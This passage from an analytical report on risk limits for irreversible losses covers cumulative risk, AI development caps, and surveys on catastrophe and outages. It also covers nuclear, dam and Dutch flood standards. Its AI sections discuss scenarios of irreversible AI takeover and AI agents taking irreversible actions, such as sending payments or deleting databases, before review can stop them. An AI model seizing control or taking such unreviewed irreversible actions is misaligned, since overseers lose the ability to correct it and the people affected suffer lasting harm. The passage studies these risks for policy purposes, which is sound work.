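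Delay can also destroy benefits permanently. If a medical system would have saved patients this year, releasing it next year doesn't bring them back. In the release decision, waiting reduces the benefit of a safe system from 10 to 8. Waiting remains the better choice as long as the later benefit is above 4.4, so delay would have to destroy more than half of the benefit before immediate release became better. If most of the benefit goes to people who can't wait, an immediate release may be right despite the irreversible harm. A limit that includes permanent losses from release but not those from delay is therefore biased towards delay.

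### How a small yearly risk accumulates

The release decision happens once, but an operator that keeps a service running takes the risk again every year. If the yearly chance of a permanent loss is p and the years are independent, the chance of at least one loss in T years is

1 − (1 − p)^T

A permanent loss with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 has about a 1% chance of happening within a decade, 9.5% within a century and 63% within a thousand years. A repairable failure with the same yearly chance would happen about once every thousand years on average, but the service would return each time. If the loss is permanent, everything that would have depended on the service in later years is lost too.

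Failure C from the earlier example has a yearly frequency of 1.14 in 10,000, or about a 1.1% chance over a century. That may be unacceptable even if the yearly figure looks small. A society that would accept at most a 1% chance of permanent loss in a century must keep the average risk from all sources to about 1 in 10,000 a year. If three companies share that allowance equally, each company's limit is about 1 in 30,000 a year.

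A constant yearly risk, however small, eventually makes the loss almost certain. The cumulative risk stays low only if the yearly risk keeps falling. If the yearly risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and declines steadily, halving every ten years, the chance of ever suffering the loss is about 1.5%. A criterion for permanent losses therefore needs a yearly limit and either a limit on the total risk over the whole period or a requirement that the yearly risk decline.

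When the risk changes from month to month, analysts add up the hazard rate over the period. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the event happens at a given moment, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the total is H, the chance of the event during the period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard rate of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a chance of about 11%.

The worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) shows how much the period over which risk is measured matters. The organisation, which forecasts AI development, proposes a monthly cap on the existential risk from each company, estimated by independent assessors with access to the companies. They have to assess the risk in advance, because a regulator can't tighten the cap after a permanent failure. In the example, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to get from fully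 automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that time. The cap lowers this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. For three companies, the organisation converts the 40% to roughly 1% per company per month.

These figures are illustrative, and their authors say they are highly uncertain about both the speed of development and the difficulty of making AI safe. They also call the cap "enormously high" compared with the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread over the hours of a month is about 14,000 times that limit, and the outcome would be far worse.

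The conversion also works only for a particular duration. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month have a combined chance of catastrophe of about 42% over 18 months. If the cap slows development so that the same progress takes 30 months, the chance rises to about 60%, although no company has broken the rule. A company might stay below the cap in the early months, but the cap doesn't require it to.

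### The hazards of running and advancing AI

A slower pace has mixed effects because time is only one source of danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the hazard of having a model in operation, which he calls state hazard, from the hazard of advancing to a stronger model, which he calls step hazard. State hazard grows with the months spent at a given level of capability. Step hazard depends on how far capability advances. His formula for the monthly hazard rate is

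λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the monthly hazard of operating the current model, k is the hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each additional 0.69 of S halves both hazards.

Suppose that operating models carries a hazard of 0.01 a month and the planned advance carries 0.12 in total, whatever its speed. If the advance takes 12 months, the hazards add up to 0.24, a 21% chance of catastrophe. If it takes 24 months with no progress on safety, they add up to 0.36, or 30%. But if the slower pace allows research that halves both hazards throughout, the total is 0.18, or 16%, so slowing down reduces risk here only because of the research.

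Waiting is harmless in the land example because the land stays as it is, but a developer that pauses while still running a dangerous model continues to face state hazard. Gan values a pause by comparing the future hazard that a month of safety research removes with the hazard of running the current model for that month. His numerical scenario gives safety research its usual 5% of compute and assumes that the developer resumes the same path after the pause. In that scenario, a pause at the start of the 18 months reduces risk, but a pause after about month 16 adds risk because the current model is dangerous by then and little of the advance remains to be made safer.

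Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the hazard rate and a deadline for development. In his scenario, the ceiling is about 0.049 a month for three companies together, and each milestone may be at most 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from operating the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard nearly six times. At the productivity he assumes, this takes at least 17 months even if the developer puts all its compute into safety research. Development may last 30 months in total, so if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

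Gan also constructs a policy that does keep them. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research and then repeats the original 18-month development path. Because compute quadruples in that year, the development work that used to take half of it takes only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety research. The policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% for the full-speed scenario. Customers receive nothing until month 30 and lose 13% of the value of five years of services. Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the assumed value.

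A regulator could instead fix how much compute goes to each activity. This makes the dates predictable but leaves the risk uncertain. In Gan's scenario, reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if the safety research proves useless, because the developer spends longer with each dangerous model.

Five inputs come from the AI Futures Project's worked example: the 18 months, the 75% and 40% chances of catastrophe, the three companies, and the roughly one year of available delay. Gan chose most of the others for illustration, including an equal split between state and step hazard at full speed. He then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would produce the 40% figure. The percentages in his results therefore show what the example implies and are not independent evidence that it is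 right. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%. Scaling down the hazards and the ceiling in proportion would lower the chances of catastrophe but leave the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 unchanged.

Gan calculates that if the developer stayed exactly at his monthly ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%. He suggests setting a budget for the cumulative hazard, which would bound the probability directly. For example, a budget of 0.05 for the whole period would keep the chance of catastrophe below 5%, and a developer that wanted more time would have to run its models more safely.

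### Catastrophe and the chance of recovery

Gan's catastrophe is permanent by definition, but many disasters leave some chance of recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, split existential risk accordingly. They count three outcomes as existential: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. If C is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and E is any of these outcomes, then

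P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Q is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes after a catastrophe, so 1 − Q is the chance of non-recovery. The last term covers existential outcomes that occur without a catastrophe. For example, people might gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back.

Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 2%, the chance that a catastrophe leads to a permanent outcome is 10%, and the chance of a gradual permanent loss is 0.1%. The existential risk is 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.001, or 0.3%. Halving either of the first two chances would reduce the total to 0.2%. Neither change would affect the risk of gradual loss, which makes up a third of the original total and which a limit on sudden disasters alone would not cover.

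A regulator also shouldn't judge safety by Q alone. In the same example, the chance of a catastrophe with recovery is 1.8% and the chance of one without recovery is 0.2%. A safeguard might reduce these to 0.8% and 0.15%. The chance of recovery after a catastrophe would then fall from 90% to 84%, even though both kinds had become rarer. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore advise comparing the joint risks. They also warn against multiplying separate recovery chances for survival, civilisation and human influence, because one cause may threaten all three.

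The formula is an identity and doesn't estimate any of its terms. Q is the hardest term to support with evidence, because a failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki say that an assessment of non-recovery by a date should report exactly that. A claim of permanence also needs an explanation of why no realistic route to recovery remains. A risk acceptance limit on "no recovery within 50 years" is easier to apply than one on "no recovery ever", as long as nobody mistakes the first for the second. Extinction is the exception because no later effort can repair it.

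### Whether review can replace prevention

An operator also needs a way to meet a strict limit on irreversible losses. For most faults, it can choose between preventing them, catching them through review, and repairing the damage. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work in the US Federal Reserve system, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that this choice disappears when harm is irreversible. They study AI agents, which take actions such as sending payments, and extend their model to many agents that share one foundation model.

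Their theorem for a single agent uses expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. Suppose that an irreversible action costs at least θ, that it occurs in a share p of the agent's sessions under the worst attack considered, and that the average covers the worst share s of sessions. Without prevention, the expected shortfall can't fall below

θ × min(1, p/s)

however much the operator spends on review and repair. In their numerical example, each irreversible action costs at least $50,000 and occurs in about 0.59% of sessions. The average covers the worst 1%. Even if review and repair eliminate every other loss, about 59% of those worst sessions contain an irreversible action. The expected shortfall is therefore nearly $30,000 or more, while the operator's limit is $2,500. In their simulation it is about $148,000, because many of the actions cost far more than the minimum. The operator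 can meet the limit only by making most such actions impossible, for example by denying the agent permission to send external payments.

The proof assumes that review and repair have no effect on the irreversible action. This is true of repair by definition, but whether it is true of review depends on the system. An employee can stop an agent's payment if it waits for approval, but if an agent can delete the only copy of a database in a second, a reviewer who reads the log afterwards is too late. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks the action with probability q, their lower bound is multiplied by 1 − q and review can partly replace prevention. They describe the result as a claim about how the controls are arranged, to be defended for each system.

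If reviewers are equally likely to miss an action whatever its size, they have to block about 98% of irreversible actions to bring the expected shortfall from $148,000 to below the $2,500 limit. If they block 90%, the expected shortfall is still about $15,000, six times the limit. Prevention has to be similarly effective, and the cheapest design in the numerical example makes about 99% of irreversible actions impossible. The theorem's strong conclusion therefore depends on assuming that review blocks no irreversible actions, but ordinary review could still block far too few of them to meet the limit.

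A per-session limit can allow many irreversible losses when an operator runs many sessions. In a separate simulation, Nagaraj and Lee let reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine. Review alone still leaves about 6.6 irreversible events per 10,000 sessions, which meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 per session. At a million sessions a year, the operator would cause about 660 irreversible losses without exceeding that limit. A yearly limit on completed irreversible actions would expose this total. The operator could still use review where a reviewer can demonstrably stop the action in time, but would have to use prevention where the action finishes before anyone can check it.

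## What surveys show about attitudes to long and permanent losses

Option value is a reason to treat permanent losses separately, but it doesn't show how much weight people put on the length, size or permanence of a loss. Researchers have tried to measure this with surveys. An analyst can convert some of the answers into exchange rates and compare them with the exponents in a weighted sum.

### Outages of up to a day

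The most detailed evidence on outage duration comes from surveys of electricity customers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory runs the Interruption Cost Estimate (ICE) Calculator, which American utilities use to estimate what power outages cost their customers. *ICE Calculator 2* (Larsen, Carney and Eto, 2026) describes the latest update, which uses valid answers from 4,156 households and 5,287 businesses and other organisations. Households said whether they would pay stated prices to avoid a particular outage, while organisations estimated what an outage would cost them. The average costs, in 2025 dollars, come from models fitted to these answers.

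| Length of outage | Cost to a household | Per hour | Cost to an organisation | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $10.91 | $5.46 | $3,571 | $1,786 |
| 8 hours | $26.62 | $3.33 | $7,708 | $964 |
| 24 hours | $56.66 | $2.36 | $13,878 | $578 |

The cost per hour falls as outages get longer. A 24-hour outage lasts twelve times as long as a two-hour one, but it costs a household 5.2 times as much and an organisation 3.9 times as much. In a weighted sum, these ratios correspond to exponents on duration of about 0.66 and 0.55. With an exponent of 1.5, the 24-hour outage would count as 42 two-hour outages, eight to eleven times the ratios from the customers' answers.

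This is partly because an interruption does damage as soon as it begins. An outage of five minutes or less costs the average organisation $548, which is 15% of the cost of a two-hour outage, even though it lasts at most 4% as long.

Averages can hide customers whose losses accelerate. The clinic with two days of printed records would report almost no cost for any outage in the table, because its serious losses would start only in outages longer than those listed. Willingness to pay also depends on what people can afford. Larsen and colleagues found that household income was a significant factor in the costs, so a regulator who took weights straight from the survey would give richer households more protection.

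Only 7.5% of the households sampled and 4.0% of the organisations gave valid answers. If people who mind outages were more likely to reply, the dollar figures are too high. The fall in cost per hour is less vulnerable to this bias, because the same respondents considered outages of several lengths and would have exaggerated the cost of both short and long ones.

### Why long, regional outages are missing

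Larsen and colleagues asked customers what they would do in an outage of more than 24 hours. Most households said they would move out temporarily, and most organisations said they would shut down until the power came back. They would then face different costs, such as hotel bills or lost contracts, which nobody can estimate from a curve fitted to shorter outages. The cost per hour might keep falling, or it might jump when a closed firm starts to lose customers permanently.

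The size of the affected area matters as well as the duration of the outage. The calculator covers localised outages, as T&D World's *Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory Help Utilities Understand Power Outage Costs* (2025) explains. A family that expects to stay with relatives across town assumes that the relatives have electricity, but in a regional outage neither the relatives nor the nearby hotels have it. Adding up individual customers' answers therefore understates the cost of an outage that affects all of them at once. According to WaterISAC, an information-sharing body for water utilities, the calculator's previous data came from 1989 to 2012 and were less accurate for widespread and long interruptions. The new data still cover only outages of up to 24 hours.

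Users of AI services could face the same difficulty. A firm whose chatbot fails can switch to a competing one, unless both run on the model that failed. The ICE figures give reason to doubt an exponent above 1 for short, isolated outages, but they offer no guidance on the 100-hour outage of failure B, the permanent loss of failure C or common-cause failures.

### One large accident or many small ones

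Farmer bent his limit line because he believed the public dreads large accidents. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) reviewed the experiments that bear on this belief. They define catastrophe aversion as preferring, between options with the same expected number of deaths, the one in which the number of deaths varies less. Of the 19 results in their table, three show catastrophe aversion, three are mixed, and 13 show the opposite preference.

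Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked 222 people about accidents on the London Underground. Of these, 67% thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse. When respondents had to allocate a safety budget, 23% chose to spend it on preventing large accidents. Slovic and colleagues (1984) gave several hundred students a similar choice between reducing the number of accidents that killed 300 people and the number that killed one. More than 70% chose to reduce the number that killed one.

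In 2010, Rheinberger estimated an exponent of 0.84 from choices between road safety policies that differed in the numbers of accidents and deaths. At that value, an accident that kills six people counts as much as about four and a half accidents that kill one person each. With an exponent of 2, it would count as much as 36.

Two of the three exceptions involve unusual respondents or an unusual hazard. Hubert and colleagues (1991) found strong aversion among 22 senior French administrators, but these officials were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about more than the deaths. Itaoka and colleagues (2006) found aversion in choices about energy that included a nuclear disaster. Rheinberger and Treich think feelings about the hazard partly explain why this result differs from the one for roads, because a nuclear accident is rare and beyond an individual's control, while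 driving is familiar and feels controllable. An AI failure may resemble the nuclear case more closely, but none of these experiments tested that.

A later survey did not replicate the third exception. Hammerton and colleagues (1982) asked 118 people whether society should sacrifice one anonymous person to save 99 others, or let each of the 100 run an independent 1 in 100 risk of death. Of the 118, 100 approved the sacrifice. When Keller and Sarin asked 53 people the same question, 42 preferred the independent risks.

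### How far to trust these answers

Wording can reverse the result. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save exactly 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. 72% of respondents chose the certain programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths. Druckman (2001) gave both descriptions at once, and 43% chose the certain programme, about midway between his results for the two separate versions. An analyst estimating an exponent from such answers would first have to decide which description is fair.

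Some of the 13 results may also reflect concerns other than the size of an accident. Keller and Sarin asked 53 respondents how to distribute a scarce serum among 100 islanders. If everyone got the same dose, each would have a 10% chance of dying. If only the 50 northerners got it, they would have a 5% chance and the southerners 15%. All but one respondent chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as evidence against catastrophe aversion because the number of deaths varies more with equal doses. But the difference is tiny, with a standard deviation of 3.0 deaths for equal doses and 2.96 for unequal ones. The respondents also judged equal doses to be fairer, so the experiment shows that people dislike leaving the southerners without serum, but it shows very little about their view of large accidents.

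Another possible explanation for exponents below 1 is numbness to large numbers. Fetherstonehaugh and colleagues (1997) found that people were largely insensitive to how many lives an intervention saved when many more were at risk. If numbness explains the exponents, a regulator has little reason to copy them, since few people would, on reflection, defend the view that the hundredth death matters less than the first.

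Rheinberger and Treich acknowledge that the evidence is limited because the choices are hypothetical, most of them put fewer than 1,000 people at risk, and respondents usually had to consider each choice in isolation and ignore its social cost. The answers therefore usually exclude the lost trust and disruption that Høj wants analysts to model directly. Someone could prefer preventing many small accidents and still support spending more to prevent a large one, if the extra money is meant to avoid its indirect consequences.

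Experiments with real money avoid some of these problems, and they also test whether people mind suffering a loss together. Friedl and colleagues (2014) found that people would pay more to insure against a loss that strikes them independently of others than against one that strikes everybody at once. This suggests that people would rather share a loss than suffer it alone, whereas Linnerooth-Bayer thought they might mind sharing it. But the stakes in such experiments are small enough for everyone to recover, and sharing a loss is less comforting when it also disables the people who would have helped.

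### Extinction and near-extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied attitudes to the most extreme permanent loss, human extinction. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Schubert and colleagues counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad", because only extinction rules out a recovery.

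Researchers gave different versions of the question to 1,251 British and 855 American participants. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version of the question | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
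| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and overlook the lost future unless something draws their attention to it. The sterility version comes closest to testing permanence alone, because nobody dies in the catastrophe. The share doubled in Britain, but the smaller rise in the United States was not statistically significant.

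The basic result is consistent with most people giving permanence some weight. Counting only deaths, the first difference is 80% of humanity and the second is 20%. A participant would choose the second only if they thought the loss of the future was at least as bad as the deaths of another 60% of humanity, or nearly five billion people. Someone who thought it was as bad as four billion deaths would still have chosen the first. Participants also only ranked the two differences, so no one can calculate from their answers how much weight they gave permanence.

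Participants did want to prevent extinction. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, the average rating was 6.0 on a seven-point scale of how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent it. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports, from five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, that people want society to devote far more resources to prevention. The median American in those studies put the chance of extinction this century at 5%.

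Schubert and colleagues warn against treating the basic answers as considered views. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. So were 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. Of those who ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version. These people had thought about the subject for longer than most, but they had also chosen the cause, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from reflection and how much from prior conviction.

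### What risk from AI people would accept

A 2025 survey of 933 Australians came closer to asking people how much risk they would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 extra years of life.

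These answers indicate a strong preference for caution, but they are not a sound basis for a numerical limit. "As safe as aviation" has no single meaning for AI. Noetel compares a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight with experts' estimates of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and says AI is at least 4,000 times riskier. The comparison depends on how often people fly and how many people a catastrophe kills. A 2% chance spread evenly over 75 years is about 1 in 3,750 a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's yearly risk would be 8,000 times the risk of a single flight. If it killed one person in ten, each person's yearly risk would be 80 times the risk of taking ten flights a year.

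The answers are also hard to combine into a single risk limit. Support for the ten-year delay doesn't mean that people would accept the 0.5% risk that remains after it, which is still far above the risk of flying. Nearly all of the sample wanted aviation's standard, but if half refuse a 1% risk in return for large benefits, up to half might accept it. People seem to answer differently when a question mentions a benefit. Noetel's article, which argues for regulation specific to AI, doesn't give the questions' exact wording, so readers can't tell whether those about delay mentioned patients who would die waiting for a medical system.

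Surveys define "catastrophe" differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines it as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* sets the threshold at more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. Under that looser definition, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue. Both surveys record how likely experts think a catastrophe is, not how much risk they would accept.

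### From an answer to a weight

Surveys are most useful where respondents report their own losses. A business that has had an outage knows roughly what it cost, and a regulator can use that figure for similar outages without asking anyone for a moral opinion. Developers could collect the same information from customers of AI services, as long as they asked about outages lasting several days and failures that also disable the alternatives.

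Survey answers about other people's deaths can test a regulator's claim to speak for the public. A regulator who defends a steep limit line by saying that people dread large accidents has some support from surveys for nuclear power, but little for roads or railways. For AI, the regulator would have to survey people and describe the outcomes in more than one way. If the preference stayed the same under each description, it could inform the choice of exponent. Otherwise, the regulator would have to choose the weight on other grounds and state them.

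Even a stable preference would not justify the weight. Rheinberger and Treich cite an example from Sunstein in which one hazard is certain to kill 200 people and another has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million, so the expected number of deaths is the same. Sunstein would deal with the second hazard first, because he thinks losing two-thirds of the American population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. He also fears that governments would put it last, since people often neglect severe but unlikely dangers. A poll could confirm that people neglect such dangers, but his argument for dealing with the second hazard first depends on what would happen to a society after such a loss.

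## Frequency and consequence limits in nuclear power, dams and flood defence

Nuclear regulators had to decide whether particular reactors could run before there was agreement on how much weight to give a disaster. Dam owners and flood engineers faced the same problem with floods that can submerge whole towns.

### British limits for nuclear sites

Britain's figures for the risk of death to a member of the public grew out of the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and HSE (1988) did so. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft of the guidance for its inspectors, keeps HSE's boundaries for the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. ONR applies these figures to risk from all sources, not just radiation. A separate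 test, which covers workers as well as the public, uses the same two numbers for the risk of death from radiation accidents alone.

ONR calls the upper boundary the basic safety level. The draft changes the name of the lower boundary from "basic safety objective" to "regulatory focus level" and warns against treating it as a target. If the operator's risk estimate is below that level, inspectors check that the estimate is credible and then move on to other issues.

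ONR uses a stepped frequency–consequence limit for accidents that expose people outside a facility to radiation. It measures the dose in millisieverts (mSv), and most people receive two or three a year from natural sources.

| Dose to a person off site | Unacceptable above | Regulatory focus ends below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1 mSv | once a year | 1 in 100 a year |
| 1–10 mSv | 1 in 10 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
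| 10–100 mSv | 1 in 100 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 100–1,000 mSv | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| More than 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |

A dose ten times as large has to be ten times as rare, so the steps follow a risk-neutral slope. They apply to the total frequency of all accidents at one facility. The equivalent table for people on the site applies to each accident separately, so it is subject to Okrent's objection that many small allowances can add up to a large risk. The test for an individual's total risk of death partly addresses this problem.

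A further limit, on societal risk, allows accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people through radiation at most once in 100,000 years, and the focus level is once in 10 million years. HSE's limit for other industries is 50 deaths once in 5,000 years. On a neutral slope, where the permitted frequency halves as the number of deaths doubles, this is equivalent to 100 deaths once in 10,000 years, so the nuclear limit is ten times as strict. The nuclear limit also covers deaths from cancer decades later. If 100,000 people each receive 20 mSv, the usual assumption of a 5% risk of fatal cancer per 1,000 mSv gives 100 eventual deaths, even if nobody dies in the accident itself.

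Operators show compliance through a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. For a complex plant, the evidence includes a probabilistic safety analysis, which traces combinations of faults to their consequences and adds up the frequencies. For its UK EPR reactor design, EDF Energy added the risks from three sources of release, including accidents that leave the core undamaged, and compared the result with the regulator's targets. ONR wants this comparison to use best estimates rather than deliberately pessimistic ones, because HSE derived the bands from actual industrial data.

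Most of the targets are guidance without legal force. A site that exceeds a basic safety level may keep operating if the operator shows that no further improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk later. ONR's reason for allowing this is that shutting down the plant at some storage sites would not reduce the risk, because the hazardous material would still be there.

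### The American safety goals

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead started from the risks that a nuclear plant's neighbours already face. Its two goals are that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying in an accident and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. NRC's *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020) expresses these goals per plant-year as a risk of early death of no more than 5 in 10 million for the average person within a mile of the site boundary, and a risk of fatal cancer of no more than 2 in a million for the average person within ten miles.

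These numbers imply background risks of 5 in 10,000 a year for accidents and 2 in 1,000 a year for cancer. In *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, a comparison of risk limits across industries, Zamalloa-Chion (2025) notes that the background figures date from the 1980s and that nobody has updated the goals since. The goals are far below Britain's limit of 1 in 10,000, but the two are not directly comparable because the goals are aims for an average neighbour and the British limit is a ceiling for the most exposed person.

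A goal stated in deaths is hard to apply because the analyst has to model the weather, the population and the evacuation as well as the reactor. NRC therefore also limits how often earlier stages of an accident may occur. Its limit on core damage, in which the fuel overheats and breaks up, is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, while France's is 1 in 100,000. For the American limit on large releases of radioactivity, Behrens and Özcan give 1 in a million in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, but Zamalloa-Chion gives 1 in 100,000. The looser figure is probably the one NRC uses to judge changes at existing plants, which covers only large *early* releases that begin before nearby residents can leave. The stricter figure probably covers all large releases from new designs.

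Dividing the goals by these limits shows how much margin the limits leave. A plant with a large early release once in 100,000 years would exceed the early-death goal only if each release killed more than 5% of the people within a mile. A plant with core damage once in 10,000 years would exceed the cancer goal only if each accident gave more than 2% of the people within ten miles a fatal cancer. In *Risk Metrics*, White derives the limits from the goals and finds them significantly conservative. The extra margin matters for losses other than death, although a designer could object that the goals don't require it.

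### The target for new reactor designs

"Core damage" means little for a reactor with fuel dissolved in molten salt. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, therefore wrote NEI 18-04, a method for assessing any design by the dose its accidents would cause. The NRC endorsed it in 2020. The designer lists possible event sequences, estimates each one's frequency and the 30-day dose at the site boundary, and plots the results against a target line.

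| Event class | Yearly frequency per plant | Target dose |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | 1 in 100 or more | 0.1 rem at once a year, rising to 1 rem at 1 in 10 and constant down to 1 in 100 |
| Design-basis event | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 rem rising to 25 rem |
| Beyond-design-basis event | 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10 million | 25 rem rising to 750 rem |

The line is straight between these anchor points on logarithmic scales. Its exponent is 1 for the most frequent events, about 1.4 for design-basis events and about 1.6 for events beyond the design basis, so it gives large doses some extra weight, but less than an exponent of 2 would. A dose of 750 rem would usually be fatal.

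In a hypothetical sequence, a pump fails, a pipe leaks and people at the site boundary receive 10 rem. The sequence has a mean frequency of 5 in 100,000 a year, which makes it a beyond-design-basis event. But the estimate is uncertain, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 10,000. Because this range crosses the 1 in 10,000 threshold between design-basis and beyond-design-basis events, the designer has to assess the sequence as both.

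At 10 rem, the highest frequency allowed under the line is about 3.7 in 10,000. The sequence's mean frequency is about a seventh of that and the upper estimate is just over half, so the sequence passes. It is still "risk-significant", a label for sequences above 1% of the target whose dose exceeds 0.0025 rem, and the equipment that controls it needs closer attention. Because the sequence is a design-basis event, the designer must also repeat the analysis assuming that only safety-related equipment works, and show that the dose stays below NRC's reference value of 25 rem, regardless of the sequence's frequency.

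Ten such sequences would each meet the limit, so NEI 18-04 adds tests of the plant as a whole. The total frequency of doses above 0.1 rem must not exceed one a year, and the plant must meet both safety goals. If everyone within ten miles received the full 10 rem, the ten sequences would produce a cancer risk of about 2.5 in a million a year and exceed the safety goal for cancer. Actual doses fall with distance from the plant, so the designer would have to calculate the average.

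Some new plants will have several small reactors, or modules. NEI 18-04 rules out any risk-significant design-basis event that causes releases from two or more modules. Rarer events may involve several modules, but the dose should stay below 25 rem. This limit on common-cause failure is much stricter than the single-module target, which rises to 750 rem.

The NRC says the line is an aid to judgement, not a regulatory limit. It also tells designers not to automatically ignore events less likely than 5 in 10 million. They have to look for "cliff-edge effects", where a small change in one condition suddenly makes the plant behave much worse.

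The 2026 proposals would give frequency classes a larger role. In May 2025, a presidential order directed NRC to adopt data-backed thresholds that keep safety assessments focused on "credible, realistic risks". In response, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes to define design-basis and beyond-design-basis events in the older licensing rules and set the thresholds between them in separate guidance. NRC would still prefer thinly populated sites, but an applicant could choose a more populated one after comparing the risks and benefits to society. Operators could also use calculated risk to show that a plant change makes no more than a minimal difference. NRC expects the whole package to save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion.

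The proposal also amends Part 53, a separate set of rules for any reactor technology. White describes how the NRC planned to build those rules around a comprehensive risk metric for the plant. Both changes rely more on calculated frequencies. This helps when a rule forces operators to spend money on an extremely unlikely event, but it is risky if analysts have wrongly judged the event too unlikely to matter.

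### Dams and dykes

The US Congress passed the Reclamation Safety of Dams Act in 1978 after several dams failed, including Teton Dam in Idaho in 1976. The Bureau of Reclamation, which owns dams across the western United States, later adopted two guidelines for each dam. The expected number of deaths should stay below 0.001 a year, and the annual probability of failure should stay below 1 in 10,000, whether or not a failure would kill anyone.

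The guideline on deaths is a line with an exponent of 1. A dam whose failure would kill 100 people may fail once in 100,000 years, and one that would kill 1,000 may fail once in a million. The line permits a failure that would kill one person once in 1,000 years, but the guideline on failure itself is ten times as strict, so even a dam in an empty valley has to be reliable. Reclamation treats both numbers as reasons for action, not as pass marks, and Zamalloa-Chion quotes its position that the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable applies anywhere on the chart.

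The next table compares three limits that earlier examples have used or that regulators apply to single sites. The Dutch line is for industrial plants.

| Deaths in one accident | British nuclear site | Reclamation dam | Dutch industrial site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | No separate limit | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

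At 1,000 deaths, the British and Dutch limits on accident frequency differ by a factor of 10,000. The British limit has a single step at 100 deaths and stays constant for larger accidents, while the Dutch limit falls with the square of the number of deaths.

The Netherlands could not hold its dykes to the industrial line, under which a flood that happens once in 10,000 years and kills 1,000 people would be 100,000 times too frequent. Much of the country lies below sea level, so the hazard already exists and the government can't simply refuse permission for it. Its flood standards, in force since 2017, instead start from the risk to each individual. By 2050, nobody behind the main defences should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of drowning in a flood.

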